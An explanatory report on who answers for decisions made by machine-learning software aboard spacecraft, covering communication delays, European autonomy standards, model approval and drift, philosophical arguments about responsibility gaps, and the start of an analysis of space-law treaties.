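# Accountability for machine-learning systems that make decisions on board spacecraft

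## Learned software on spacecraft and the limits of remote supervision

Most spacecraft carry no crew, and operators on the ground control them by radio. For most of the history of spaceflight, those operators made nearly every choice in advance. They wrote a list of timed commands, sent it up and studied the data that came back. Engineers always left a few choices to the spacecraft. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) mentions spacecraft that point themselves at the Sun when power runs low, or that enter a protective state after a fault. In both cases an engineer wrote the rule, and anyone who wants to know why the spacecraft acted can read it.

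A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, so it has no such rule to read. A developer starts with a mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and runs it on examples, such as photographs that geologists have labelled. A training program then adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match the geologists' labels closely enough. The resulting file of numbers may identify layered rocks very well without containing a definition of a layered rock.

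The European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry write common standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). The ECSS *Machine learning handbook* (2024) concludes that existing ECSS requirements on software quality suit deterministic control algorithms, and that projects cannot use those requirements to verify a learned model for a critical function. The handbook excludes the most critical category of software.

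### What a learned model may decide

An onboard decision is one that the spacecraft makes and acts on without waiting for approval from the ground. Many are modest, such as a camera satellite deleting cloudy images to save room for clear ones, or a rover choosing which rock to examine while its scientists sleep. In *Science Autonomy using Machine Learning for Astrobiology*, a white paper led from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Da Poian, Theiling and colleagues (2025) want future missions to select samples on the spot and to decide whether to store a measurement, transmit it or take another. ECSS's list of possible uses goes further, including vision-based navigation and the control of attitude and orbit (where the spacecraft points and how it moves).

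Distance is one reason to let spacecraft make decisions on board. Another is that instruments now produce more data than a distant spacecraft can send home, as Da Poian and colleagues point out, so something on board has to choose what to send. *Space AI*, Wang's (2025) survey of the field, also argues that dense satellite constellations and autonomous rovers often exceed what continuous human oversight can manage.

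Not all software that makes decisions on board a spacecraft is a learned model. AutoNav, the driving software on NASA's Perseverance rover, builds three-dimensional maps of the ground ahead, identifies hazards and plans a route around them, but NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the rover, does not describe AutoNav as a learned model. Distance limits the supervision of both kinds of software. Learned models are harder still to supervise because the people who approve them cannot inspect the reasons for their decisions line by line.

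### Light delay and contact gaps

Light delay and contact gaps are separate obstacles to human intervention. Light delay is the time a radio signal takes to travel between Earth and the spacecraft, measured one way unless stated otherwise. A contact gap is a period when the spacecraft has no radio link to the ground, whatever its distance. Paying for more antennas or relay satellites can shorten many contact gaps but not light delay.

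A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on how far apart they are. These times come from dividing the distances in NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet*, 55.7 to 401.3 million kilometres, by the speed of light, 299,792 kilometres a second. The operators of the Mars Express orbiter give slightly different figures, about 4 and 24 minutes, in ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*. The 6 to 44 minutes in the Canadian Space Agency's *Distances between Earth and the International Space Station, the Moon and Mars* match the round trip.

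Controllers on Earth can intervene only after news of trouble reaches them and their command travels back, so the relevant delay is the round trip. JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover ‘Takes the Wheel’* (2021) gives 120 metres an hour as the top speed that AutoNav and other improvements might allow. At that speed, the rover would cover about 89 metres during the longest round trip, 44.6 minutes. A later JPL page, *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Is Breaking Records*, gives 0.1 miles (about 160 metres) an hour, at which the rover would cover roughly 120 metres in the same time. Neither distance accounts for the time controllers need to understand the situation and agree on a command.

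In low Earth orbit, gaps in contact limit supervision more than signal delay does. A signal takes between 1 and 8 thousandths of a second to travel between a satellite 400 kilometres up, the height of the International Space Station, and any ground station that has it in view. But the Earth blocks the view most of the time. The satellite is above a given station's horizon for at most about 11 per cent of each 92-minute orbit, or ten minutes, and because the Earth turns beneath the orbit, many passes miss the station entirely. An operator with a single antenna can therefore be out of contact for most of the day.

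Distant spacecraft also have gaps in contact. About every two years, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, an alignment called solar conjunction, and hot gas from the Sun can corrupt radio signals. NASA therefore sent no commands to its Mars spacecraft from 11 to 25 November 2023, as it explained in JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low*. Universe Today, a space news site, reported that health updates kept arriving except during the two days when the Sun blocked Mars completely. For most of that fortnight, controllers could monitor their spacecraft but not safely send them commands.

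Mission teams can predict when a conjunction will interrupt communication, but not when a fault will. NASA had already lost contact with the orbiter MAVEN before Mars's next conjunction, and it resumed its attempts to re-establish contact when the conjunction ended in January 2026 (NASA, 2026).

### Three forms of oversight

People can oversee a spacecraft's onboard decisions in three ways. They can require the spacecraft to get a person's approval before it acts, or let it act while a person watches and can interrupt. Afterwards, they can review what happened and change the software or its permissions if necessary.

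Light delay slows human approval but does not rule it out, and approval remains practical when the target will not change during the wait. A rover on Mars that has found an interesting rock can send a picture to Earth and wait 6 to 45 minutes for the signals to travel both ways, plus however long the discussion takes, because the rock will still be there. A dust devil will be gone by then, and a probe crossing a plume of vapour at speed will have left it behind.

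A remote supervisor cannot stop an act that finishes, or does its damage, within one signal round trip. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, the one-way delay was 13 minutes 48 seconds, and ESA's operators remarked that the whole landing would fit within the half hour needed to send a report and receive a reply. At the Moon, where the round trip takes about 2.5 seconds, a person can still halt a slow vehicle. Review afterwards is possible with any delay, because reviewers only have to wait for the data.

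During a contact gap, operators can neither approve a spacecraft's decisions nor stop them. They can give approval beforehand, but only for situations they have foreseen. They can review decisions only after contact resumes, and the review depends on what the spacecraft stored. A model that deletes images to save memory and bandwidth can also delete evidence of its own mistakes. If the spacecraft sends down only the images it kept, reviewers can check those but cannot see any good ones it deleted.

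Mission teams respond by approving plans or systems instead of individual actions. Perseverance's drivers cannot steer with a joystick, as JPL explains, so a team plans a route, approves it and transmits it. The rover drives the route the next day, and AutoNav works out the details. With a learned model, approval is further removed from individual actions, because people approve the model itself and its operating envelope, which is the set of conditions it may operate in and actions it may take. Some designs add runtime assurance, a separate and simpler mechanism that checks the model's commands in flight and blocks or corrects those that would break a set limit.

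### Safe mode and the European autonomy levels

Safe mode, the oldest substitute for direct human control, is a minimal, stable state that a spacecraft enters after a fault and in which it waits for instructions. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), the current European standard on how operators must be able to control a spacecraft, requires safe mode to keep communication with the ground open and leaves recovery to ground control, so a person approves the restart. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends that a spacecraft be able to survive in safe mode for ten days longer than the longest solar conjunction, or about 24 days if that conjunction lasts two weeks.

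Safe mode protects only the spacecraft itself. Under the ECSS standard, a spacecraft may enter it only when a fault affects a critical function of the whole system. A model that passes over the best rock in a crater or deletes a month of useful images would not trigger it. ECSS does require that the ground be able to switch off each autonomous function individually, so operators can stop a bad model, though often only after it has made a mistake.

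ECSS also defines four levels for how much of a mission the spacecraft executes by itself. The last column below is an interpretation of what each level means for oversight and is not part of the standard.

| Level | What happens on board | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The ground controls operations in real time; stored commands cover safety only | During the operation |
| E2 | The spacecraft carries out a schedule that the ground prepared | In the schedule, beforehand |
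| E3 | The spacecraft responds to events and runs stored procedures | In the procedures and their triggers, beforehand |
| E4 | The spacecraft replans its own activities to reach a goal | In the goal, beforehand |

Baker, who works for the defence contractor BlueHalo, and Phillips, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, grade authority more directly, on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2 the onboard system may suggest remedies for a fault, but the ground must start them. At level 3 it handles faults on its own but still submits plans for the whole mission for approval. At level 4 it also carries out those plans on its own, and the ground checks its decisions on a regular schedule. At level 5 the checks are only occasional. Scheduled checks are closer to review than to live supervision, so even in this scheme the most autonomous spacecraft leave operators little opportunity to intervene partway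 through an action.

Neither scale records whether the software learns. ECSS describes E3 as "adaptive", meaning that operations respond to events, which fixed, hand-written procedures can do. An E4 spacecraft might replan repeatedly with a model whose parameters never change. Baker and Phillips note that a scheme from an industrial advisory group to NATO does make the distinction, putting autonomous systems that learn on a higher level than those that do not.

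### One model from training to retirement

If approval attaches to the model, it matters who gives it. When ECSS published its handbook, no space agency had finished writing standards for qualifying AI, and each project defined its own. ECSS (2025) has since listed a standard on machine-learning software among its documents. Who signs, and under what title, still varies by project, but ordinary engineering practice suggests a pattern. Suppose a mission team wants a model that picks rocks for a rover's spectrometer, which measures composition.

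Scientists first describe the rocks they care about, and systems engineers turn the description into a requirement that sets the task and the operating envelope, for example daylight images of targets within a few metres, with no movement of the arm. The project manager normally signs the requirement after a formal review. Few labelled pictures exist of a place that nobody has visited, so Da Poian and colleagues recommend training models on Earth and then fine-tuning them, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples closer to the mission's targets. Archives from earlier missions are of limited help because instrument teams work out many of their procedures during operations, long after the archive is designed, and key descriptions of the data often go missing. The lead scientist is the natural person to vouch for the labels, but this sign-off probably has the least precedent,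 since hand-written software has no training set to approve.

The software lead then accepts the trained model for testing. The model may be too big for the spacecraft's computer. Curiosity, for example, runs on a processor design from the 1990s. Engineers working with slow flight computers tend to use small models or compressed versions of larger ones. A compressed model can produce different outputs from the original, so the team has to test the version that will fly. Product assurance engineers, who check quality from outside the development team, sign the test evidence, and a review board and the project manager accept the model for launch.

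After arrival, a careful operations team runs the model for a while without letting its choices take effect and compares them with what the scientists would have picked. The mission manager or the head of operations then authorises it to act. Conditions begin to change as dust settles on the lens, the detector ages and the rover drives into terrain unlike anything in the training set. Drift is a change in the data a model receives, or in what the data mean, that makes the model less accurate. A change in meaning is easy to overlook. For example, a motor current that signalled a fault when the motor was new may be normal once the motor is worn.

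Drift limits how long any approval remains valid. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of US workshops, concluded that a safety argument is useful only in its intended context and that no one can settle the question of a system's safety once and for all. Detecting drift on a spacecraft is slow because someone has to obtain correct answers to compare with the model's, and those answers depend on data that the link may not have the capacity to carry.

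When the operations team finds that accuracy has slipped, it can narrow the operating envelope, switch the model off or ask for a new one. A change board with members from engineering, science and operations usually decides whether to approve a replacement, and the mission manager authorises its transmission. Prudent teams keep the old version on board to allow rollback, a return to earlier approved software. Operators retire a model by disabling it permanently. Under the ECSS standard, a function that the ground has disabled in normal operation must stay disabled until the ground re-enables it. Someone should also archive the model, its training data and its decision record, the stored data from which people can later reconstruct what the system received, evaluated and did, and which version was running. Archiving has no equivalent of the deadlines that force people to sign the earlier approvals.

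### What it means for a model to mature after launch

Engineers speak of software maturing in flight, and for a learned model the phrase can describe three quite different arrangements.

A frozen model keeps the same parameters for as long as it is in use, so the approval given before launch still applies to the model in flight. This is the main attraction of freezing. Over time, operators learn where the model fails and may widen or narrow its operating envelope accordingly. Its performance can still drift if its inputs change, for example when a camera lens gets dirty.

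In a ground update, people on Earth prepare a new or retrained model and send it to a spacecraft in flight, so the system matures through a succession of versions. Light delay hardly matters because nobody needs a reply within the hour, but gaps in contact and low bandwidth can hold up a large file. Each version stays fixed until the next update, so a team can repeat all the tests and sign-offs for each one and later identify exactly which version made each decision. The team may not do so during a busy mission.

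In onboard adaptation, the spacecraft updates the model's parameters itself, using data gathered in flight. This is potentially the fastest way to correct drift, because the spacecraft does not have to send raw data home or wait for a new file. However, the updated model is no longer the version that people signed off, and it may never have existed on Earth or been tested by an engineer. People can still approve the method of adaptation, the data it may use and the limits on how far the parameters can move. But they cannot inspect each updated model before it is used unless the spacecraft waits for them, which gives up much of the advantage.

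Onboard adaptation means that a model's parameters change on the spacecraft. Da Poian and colleagues look forward to instruments that retune themselves as measurements come in, but a model with fixed parameters could control that retuning, so it would not necessarily count as onboard adaptation.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist.

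Some scholars would define accountability as reporting and debate, without consequences. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely providing information. The sanction need not follow, and it need not come from the forum. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it. Publishing data is therefore not accountability by itself, since it obliges no one in particular to answer for anything. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later article by Bovens, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a term of praise for officials who behave well, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. The mechanism is the useful notion for a spacecraft because one can check who must explain a decision, to whom, and what could happen next.

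Under this definition, the actor has to be a person or an organisation, such as the scientist who vouched for the labels, the manager who authorised the upload, or the agency or company that employed them both. A learned model cannot be the actor because it has no obligations and cannot face consequences. Da Poian and colleagues call explainable decisions crucial for accountability, and a forum would certainly want them, but an explanation generated by software is evidence for an account that someone still has to give.

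Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective, which matters in practice on a long mission. Someone may ask in the ninth year about an image deleted in the second, when the model has been replaced three times and the manager who approved it has retired. The organisation can still owe an answer, but it can give a good one only if somebody kept the records.

Accountability, moral responsibility and liability are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise. An engineer who hid a bad test result is blameworthy even if nobody ever asks about it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for damage. A company can pay in full without explaining what happened, and some laws impose the duty without any finding of fault. A person can also be accountable without being blameworthy or liable. For example, a mission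 manager might answer every question from a review board, and lose the post, over a failure that no reasonable person could have foreseen and that injured no one else. Onboard adaptation makes moral responsibility especially hard to assign, because the people who approved the model may have been unable to predict how it would change. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

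## Philosophical arguments about responsibility for a machine that learns after launch

The philosophical debate about responsibility gaps in learning machines began with Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias imagines two Mars rovers that each fall into a hole and asks who is responsible. His answer is nobody in both cases, but for different reasons, and philosophers have mostly argued about the second case.

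### The two rovers

A NASA technician on Earth steers the first rover by remote control. A sandstorm has obscured the view, and radio signals take 20 minutes to reach Mars. The rover falls into a hole. Matthias thinks we would not hold the technician responsible, and that there is no one else to hold responsible. Society treats the loss as an accident and spreads the cost, for example through taxation or insurance.

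The second rover steers around obstacles by itself and learns as it goes. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image of the terrain with an estimate of how easy the crossing was. When it later records a similar image, it uses the stored estimate to decide whether to cross or go around. This is in effect onboard adaptation, because the stored examples shape the rover's later behaviour much as parameters would. This rover falls into a hole too. The operator can point out that no command from Earth sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly coded, and that the fatal choice depended on information the rover gathered on Mars.

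In ordinary practice, as Matthias describes it, a machine's operating manual sets out what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. No one can specify in a manual what a machine will do if the machine keeps revising the rules it acts on.

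The argument behind the second case has three premises:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it.
2. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice between alternatives, so a person who cannot predict what a machine will do does not control it.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so neither its operator nor its maker can predict its particular actions.

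It follows that neither of them is responsible for those actions. Matthias does not think giving up such machines is a realistic way to avoid this conclusion, and he lists planetary exploration among the tasks too complex for simple, verifiable programs. He treats moral responsibility and legal liability together.

Delay and bad weather excuse the technician who steers the first rover. The operator of the second has an excuse because the rover steers itself, and the same excuse would apply if it ran hand-written software such as AutoNav. The programmer, however, has an excuse only if the software learns. A programmer of hand-written software can read its rules, find the faulty one and correct it, and Matthias holds that programmer responsible for any misbehaviour.

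Matthias describes an autonomous agent, such as an autonomous space vehicle, as acting "outside the observation horizon of its creator", who may hear of a fault too late to intervene. Distance therefore makes the machine's errors hard to interrupt, when they are already hard to predict because it learns.

The loss of control comes in degrees. Nobody can read what a trained neural network has stored, but engineers can still probe it with test inputs. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, the system may go on learning while in use, so even the test results go out of date. Some errors are unavoidable as the system improves, so Matthias writes that the designer "must explicitly permit them". Several of the replies start from the point that permitting errors is itself a human act. The first rover raises a similar question about whether someone is responsible for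 deciding to drive in a sandstorm, even if the technician who cannot see the hole has a good excuse.

### Arrangements and chains of command

Deborah Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, separates the decision to use a machine that nobody can understand or control from the decision to accept that nobody will answer for what it does. The first decision does not commit people to the second, so any responsibility gap would be the result of human choices. Johnson adopts Bovens's definition of accountability and adds that norms and expectations determine who answers to whom, whatever the technology. A space agency could decide before launch that a named manager will answer to a review board for everything a learning rover does.

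Johnson also denies that technological development will inevitably produce machines beyond human control. Funders, regulators and engineers influence what gets built, and they can keep some levels of a machine's behaviour under human control while leaving others to the machine. A rover team might let the software revise its terrain estimates but not its slope limit.

An agency can always name somebody as responsible, but Matthias was concerned with whether this treats that person fairly. It seems fair to ask a manager to explain a loss. Blaming the manager needs a further reason, especially if someone else decided that the rover should learn. Johnson cites some philosophers who hold that responsibility does not require control, and others who think engineers take on this responsibility when they enter the profession.

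Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, keeps the requirement and argues that people in command can meet it. He writes about autonomous weapons, but his wider aim is to show that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. In one of his cases, a commander orders a weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, with no communication during the mission. The weapon finds and attacks a target. A spacecraft in a contact gap is in much the same position relative to its operators.

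Whether the commander controlled the attack depends on what counts as control. Under Himmelreich's demanding test, a person controls an outcome if there is an order they could give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and would not occur otherwise. The commander does not control whether the weapon hits this particular target, because in a similar situation it might have chosen another target or none. But the commander does control whether there is any risk of an attack, because there would have been none without the order. Himmelreich calls this wider result, in which the weapon hits some target or none, a "probabilistic outcome". Similarly, a manager who lets a learning rover drive itself controls whether it runs the risk of falling into a hole, but not whether it falls into a particular hole.

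A person can be answerable for a risk without being to blame for the result. Himmelreich imagines the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team has to justify the decision and perhaps apologise, even though the result was the opposite of what the order was meant to achieve, but deserves blame only if the decision was reckless or negligent. Failing to foresee a particular error is no excuse either, because anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes mistake its target, and armed forces test new weapons to find out how often.

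This solution makes the commander responsible for taking a risk and not, strictly, for the attack that followed, a drawback Himmelreich accepts. Philosophers who want to go further can say that people are responsible for whatever results from an earlier act they controlled, which would make the manager responsible for this hole as well.

The comparison with a space mission is imperfect. Himmelreich assumes that each level of command has its own separate domain, but the approvals behind a learned model overlap, from its training labels to its release in flight. The argument also applies only to people who had a real choice about deployment, which excludes an operator without the authority to switch off learning.

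### Four gaps and meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to one another what they did and why, as when operators cannot tell a mission's scientists why a rover ignored a promising rock. In a public accountability gap, a public body cannot explain itself to citizens or a parliament, perhaps because a contractor keeps the details secret. In an active responsibility gap, people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out, as when every engineer on a project assumes that someone else is checking for drift.

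None of the four responsibility gaps requires a machine that learns in use. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a large bureaucracy can produce them without any computers. So a mission may have an accountability gap even if its model is frozen, and somebody may still be plainly to blame when a model adapts on board.

One proposed remedy is meaningful human control, an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to specify the kind of control that prevents unreasonable risks and ensures that someone is answerable when something goes wrong. They set two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the whole system, including its people and organisations, to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least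 one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can and cannot do, recognises that others may legitimately hold them to account, and is able to fulfil that role.

Neither condition for meaningful human control requires anyone to watch the machine live, so light delay does not rule out such control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that a car driving itself in a dedicated lane, with readable signs and fairly predictable traffic, could satisfy both conditions. They are much more doubtful about learning systems that can reprogram themselves, because it may not be possible to show that the changes follow the reasons of their designers, regulators and users. A spacecraft that keeps learning after launch would therefore need limits that its team can show are effective.

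Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that unpredictability is not always an excuse. A commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can be to blame when it kills civilians, and so can a car company manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road. They find it more controversial to extend this to developers, who have less power over such decisions. They do not say how much knowledge is "sufficient" for the tracing condition, which is the hard question for a rover that rewrites its own estimates. If nobody on the mission knows enough, there is still a responsibility gap, though the people who set the mission up that way may be to blame for it.

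### Whether a gap would matter

Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps may exist but asks when they occur and why anyone should worry about them. Königs defines a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for what a system does, because the system is autonomous. The first rover does not create a gap in this sense, since a human steered it.

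In Königs's example, an engineer builds a highly autonomous vehicle, makes no effort to anticipate or reduce its risks, and sends it out, where it injures bystanders. The engineer could not have predicted the accident, but is clearly to blame. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless and nobody meant harm, and challenges those who believe in such gaps to describe these situations.

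This also weakens the most common worry about responsibility gaps, that people who cannot be blamed will stop taking care. Johnson wants to keep humans responsible partly to maintain pressure on developers, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that designers and operators who can escape blame will have less reason to prevent harm. Königs replies that it remains fair to blame careless people, make them pay and punish them. The gap is then limited to losses that happen despite due care.

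Marc Champagne published an answer in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025). He argues partly from the meaning of words, holding that an absence of responsibility that bothers nobody is not a responsibility gap, just as a calamity that bothers nobody is not a calamity. Königs had anticipated this point and was ready to say that, on that definition, gaps do not exist. Champagne would count that as progress, so on this point they differ mainly over what to call a loss for which nobody is to blame.

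Champagne's more serious argument is that nobody can take due care over a truly autonomous machine, because its maker cannot foresee or limit what it does. Once the machine is released, Champagne argues, its acts have no causal link to its maker and cannot be due to anyone's carelessness. But this holds only for autonomy in a strict sense that resembles free will, and Champagne says that nobody has yet built a robot capable of making its own decisions. A rover that revises its terrain estimates by a method engineers wrote does not have this kind of autonomy. The engineers can change the method, cap the revisions or leave learning switched off. Champagne's practical advice, to demand answerability from the people who release a machine before they release it, suits such a rover better than the argument does. A signed approval to let the rover learn could provide that answerability.

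Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further than Königs and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either no one is to blame for the harm or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They worry instead about machines that pose more risk than is morally acceptable, a problem they call a control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define that gap as the difference between the control an agent exercises and the control it morally should have. For a rover, the question of whether there is a control gap would come up before the loss, when the team decides how freely the model may learn.

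### A frozen model, a ground update and onboard adaptation

The third premise is much weaker for a frozen model, because the team can test the exact version that will fly. That version can still make an error on unfamiliar ground that nobody predicted. If failing to predict a particular error excused everybody, it would excuse them here too, and learning after launch would make no difference. If instead the team is responsible for a frozen model because it knew roughly how often and in what conditions the model fails, the same kind of knowledge should make it responsible for an adapting model, wherever the team can get that knowledge.

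Matthias rejects this kind of knowledge in a footnote, arguing that even if 97 per cent of lifts operate within 1 per cent of their optimal performance, that does not guarantee against errors and so is not a useful answer to the question of responsibility. Himmelreich's commander is answerable because of exactly this kind of knowledge. Much of the dispute is about whether such knowledge is enough for responsibility, and Himmelreich has the stronger position. An airline that flies with a part known to fail once in a hundred flights cannot excuse a crash by saying that it did not know which flight would be the one. In another footnote, Matthias makes a similar concession, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without advertising its dangers. Matthias calls this "a different point", but it is close to the main one for a space mission.

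The programmer of the second rover loses the best excuse if the update comes from the ground. The new model may depend on images from Mars that nobody had seen at launch, but people on Earth selected those images, trained the model and authorised its transmission. They could test the new version before sending it. If they automate the retraining and skip the tests, they may, by their own choice, know no more about the new model than they would after onboard adaptation.

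Joshua Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decisionmaking*, uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Operators learn from experience when to trust a model, and after an update that experience may mislead them. They may know which version ignored a rock, and that the previous version would have selected it, but be unable to explain why. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, this is a gap in moral accountability but not necessarily in culpability, since someone could have compared the two versions on the same images before the upload.

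Successive updates can also make it hard to identify who is to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, compares this to stepping in chewing gum on a pavement. Whoever dropped it is to blame, but the pedestrian will never find out who that was. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes the name "epistemic responsibility gap" for the difficulty of identifying the person to blame. A mission would face this difficulty if it had lost the approval papers for the third of its five models. Better archives would solve the problem, but they would not help if nobody had been responsible in the first place.

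Matthias had onboard adaptation in mind, and his argument is strongest there because nobody could have tested the version that caused the loss. But people still decided to switch learning on and set its limits, and they decide whether to leave it on. When contact resumes, operators can see what the spacecraft has done and can switch learning off. If a rover has begun to choose strange routes and they let it continue, they have made a new decision with better information than they had at launch. Light delay and contact gaps only postpone that decision, unless the first error destroys the spacecraft.

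### Answering for a class of errors

The programmer of the second rover could have foreseen more than the defence implies. In Matthias's account, the programmer assumes that similar terrain will produce similar images, but the rover relies on the reverse, that similar images show similar terrain. That is false wherever solid ground and a thin crust over a hollow look alike, and an engineer can know this before launch without knowing where any hollow is.

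The rover also learns only from ground it has crossed. If it overestimates the difficulty of some kind of terrain, it will avoid that terrain and never collect the evidence needed to correct the estimate. An underestimate may be discovered only when the rover is lost.

So the people who permit this rover to learn can describe at least two classes of error in advance. They can add runtime assurance that stops the rover when its wheels begin to sink, restrict learning to a choice among routes that have already passed a fixed hazard check, or accept the risk because they think the science is worth it. Somebody can explain any of these decisions to a review board. If the rover then breaks through a crust, whoever permitted the learning is answerable for running that risk, even though nobody could have identified that spot in advance. Whether that person also deserves blame depends on how much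 care the team took.

The class of errors that people are expected to foresee has to be reasonably specific. Anyone can foresee that something may go wrong, and Himmelreich accepts an expectation nearly as general, that a weapon may hit the wrong target. If such general foresight were enough for blame, people would be to blame for every failure of every machine. A class of errors is more useful when a team can use its description to decide what to test or limit. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a particular result can be and still belong to the risk that someone chose to take. An ageing camera and a learning method might interact to cause a loss in a way that no reasonable engineer would have considered. If everyone had taken due care, nobody would deserve blame for that loss, but someone would still owe an explanation, much as with the first rover.

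Somebody must also decide how many errors of a foreseeable kind are acceptable. The philosophers Simpson and Müller would set the tolerance for failure as low as technically feasible and accept that nobody is to blame for the remaining accidents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves the decision to engineers, who may sincerely believe they did everything anyone could expect even if well-informed outsiders would disagree. They point to medical negligence, where courts have moved away from relying only on other doctors' opinions. For a rover, this is a reason to have people outside the team that built the model review the limits on its learning.

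### Questions that need evidence

How well people can predict a learning machine varies from one machine to the next, and engineers have to find out by testing. Matthias supports the third premise by describing programming techniques and a few devices, some of them partly imaginary. A rover that can adjust five numbers within fixed ranges may be easier to predict than a frozen network with millions of parameters operating on ground unlike anything in its training set. Engineers also have to test the limits on learning, because a limit makes errors rarer only if it works on the actual spacecraft.

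Philosophers cannot work out from first principles what due care requires. Königs admits that it is hard to say how much effort an engineer owes when the technology is new and unpredictable, and expects that people will sometimes be blamed more than they deserve and sometimes less. Engineering standards and past failures can make the requirement more definite. Judging whether a particular manager understood the model and had the power to stop it requires evidence from that project.

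*Responsibility gaps and technology* traces the dispute to older disagreements about responsibility itself, including how much weight to give reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Better evidence would therefore not settle it entirely. Two people could agree exactly on how often a model fails and still disagree about whether the manager who let it learn deserves blame.

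## Legal analysis of who answers for harm caused in space

Space lawyers start with the liability of States, whereas philosophers who write about learning machines mostly ask whether a person deserves blame. Treaties from the 1960s and 1970s make States liable to one another for damage by spacecraft, including privately owned ones. If a satellite falls on a village, that country's government can claim compensation without showing that anyone made a mistake. If the satellite hits another satellite, the claim depends on fault, which raises many of the difficulties that lead philosophers to describe a responsibility gap.

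### Responsibility, liability and control in the Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basic treaty of space law. According to Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, 115 countries had ratified it by the end of November 2024. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs publishes its text with those of the later space treaties in *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*. Articles VI, VII and VIII matter most when a spacecraft causes harm.

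Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each State responsible for its "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. Responsibility here means answering for a breach of an international obligation. States do not normally answer for what private companies do, so the article is an exception. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, traces the article to a compromise between the United States, which wanted companies to be free to operate in space, and the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban them. Article VI also requires the "appropriate" State to authorise private activities and supervise them continuously.

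The treaty does not define "national" or "appropriate". Pedrazzi thinks that the State where a company works and the State whose nationality it holds can both qualify, so several States may be responsible for one satellite. The treaty also does not explain what continuing supervision involves, but it can hardly end with the launch licence. A regulator that approved one model and never asked about its replacements would struggle to show that it had supervised continuously.

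Lawyers also disagree about how far a State's responsibility for private operators goes. On the prevailing reading, everything a private operator does in space counts as an act of its State. Pedrazzi has defended a narrower reading, under which a State answers only for its own failures to authorise and supervise. It is not responsible if it did both properly and the activity was beyond its control. A State whose companies fly unpredictable models would much prefer the narrower reading. On either reading, a State injured by a collision would have to identify an obligation that was breached, such as the duty in Article IX to act with due regard to other States' interests, because a collision is not in itself a breach.

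Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, a State is liable for damage if it launches an object, if it procures the launch, or if the launch takes place from its territory or facility. Pedrazzi finds it strange that neither this article nor the later Liability Convention links these launching States to the State responsible under Article VI.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the State that registers a spacecraft keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space. This is legal authority, and it continues even when the spacecraft is out of radio contact. Graham, Thangavel and Martin (2023), in *New Challenges for International Space Law*, infer that the registering State's national law also governs any AI on board.

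### Absolute liability on Earth and fault in orbit

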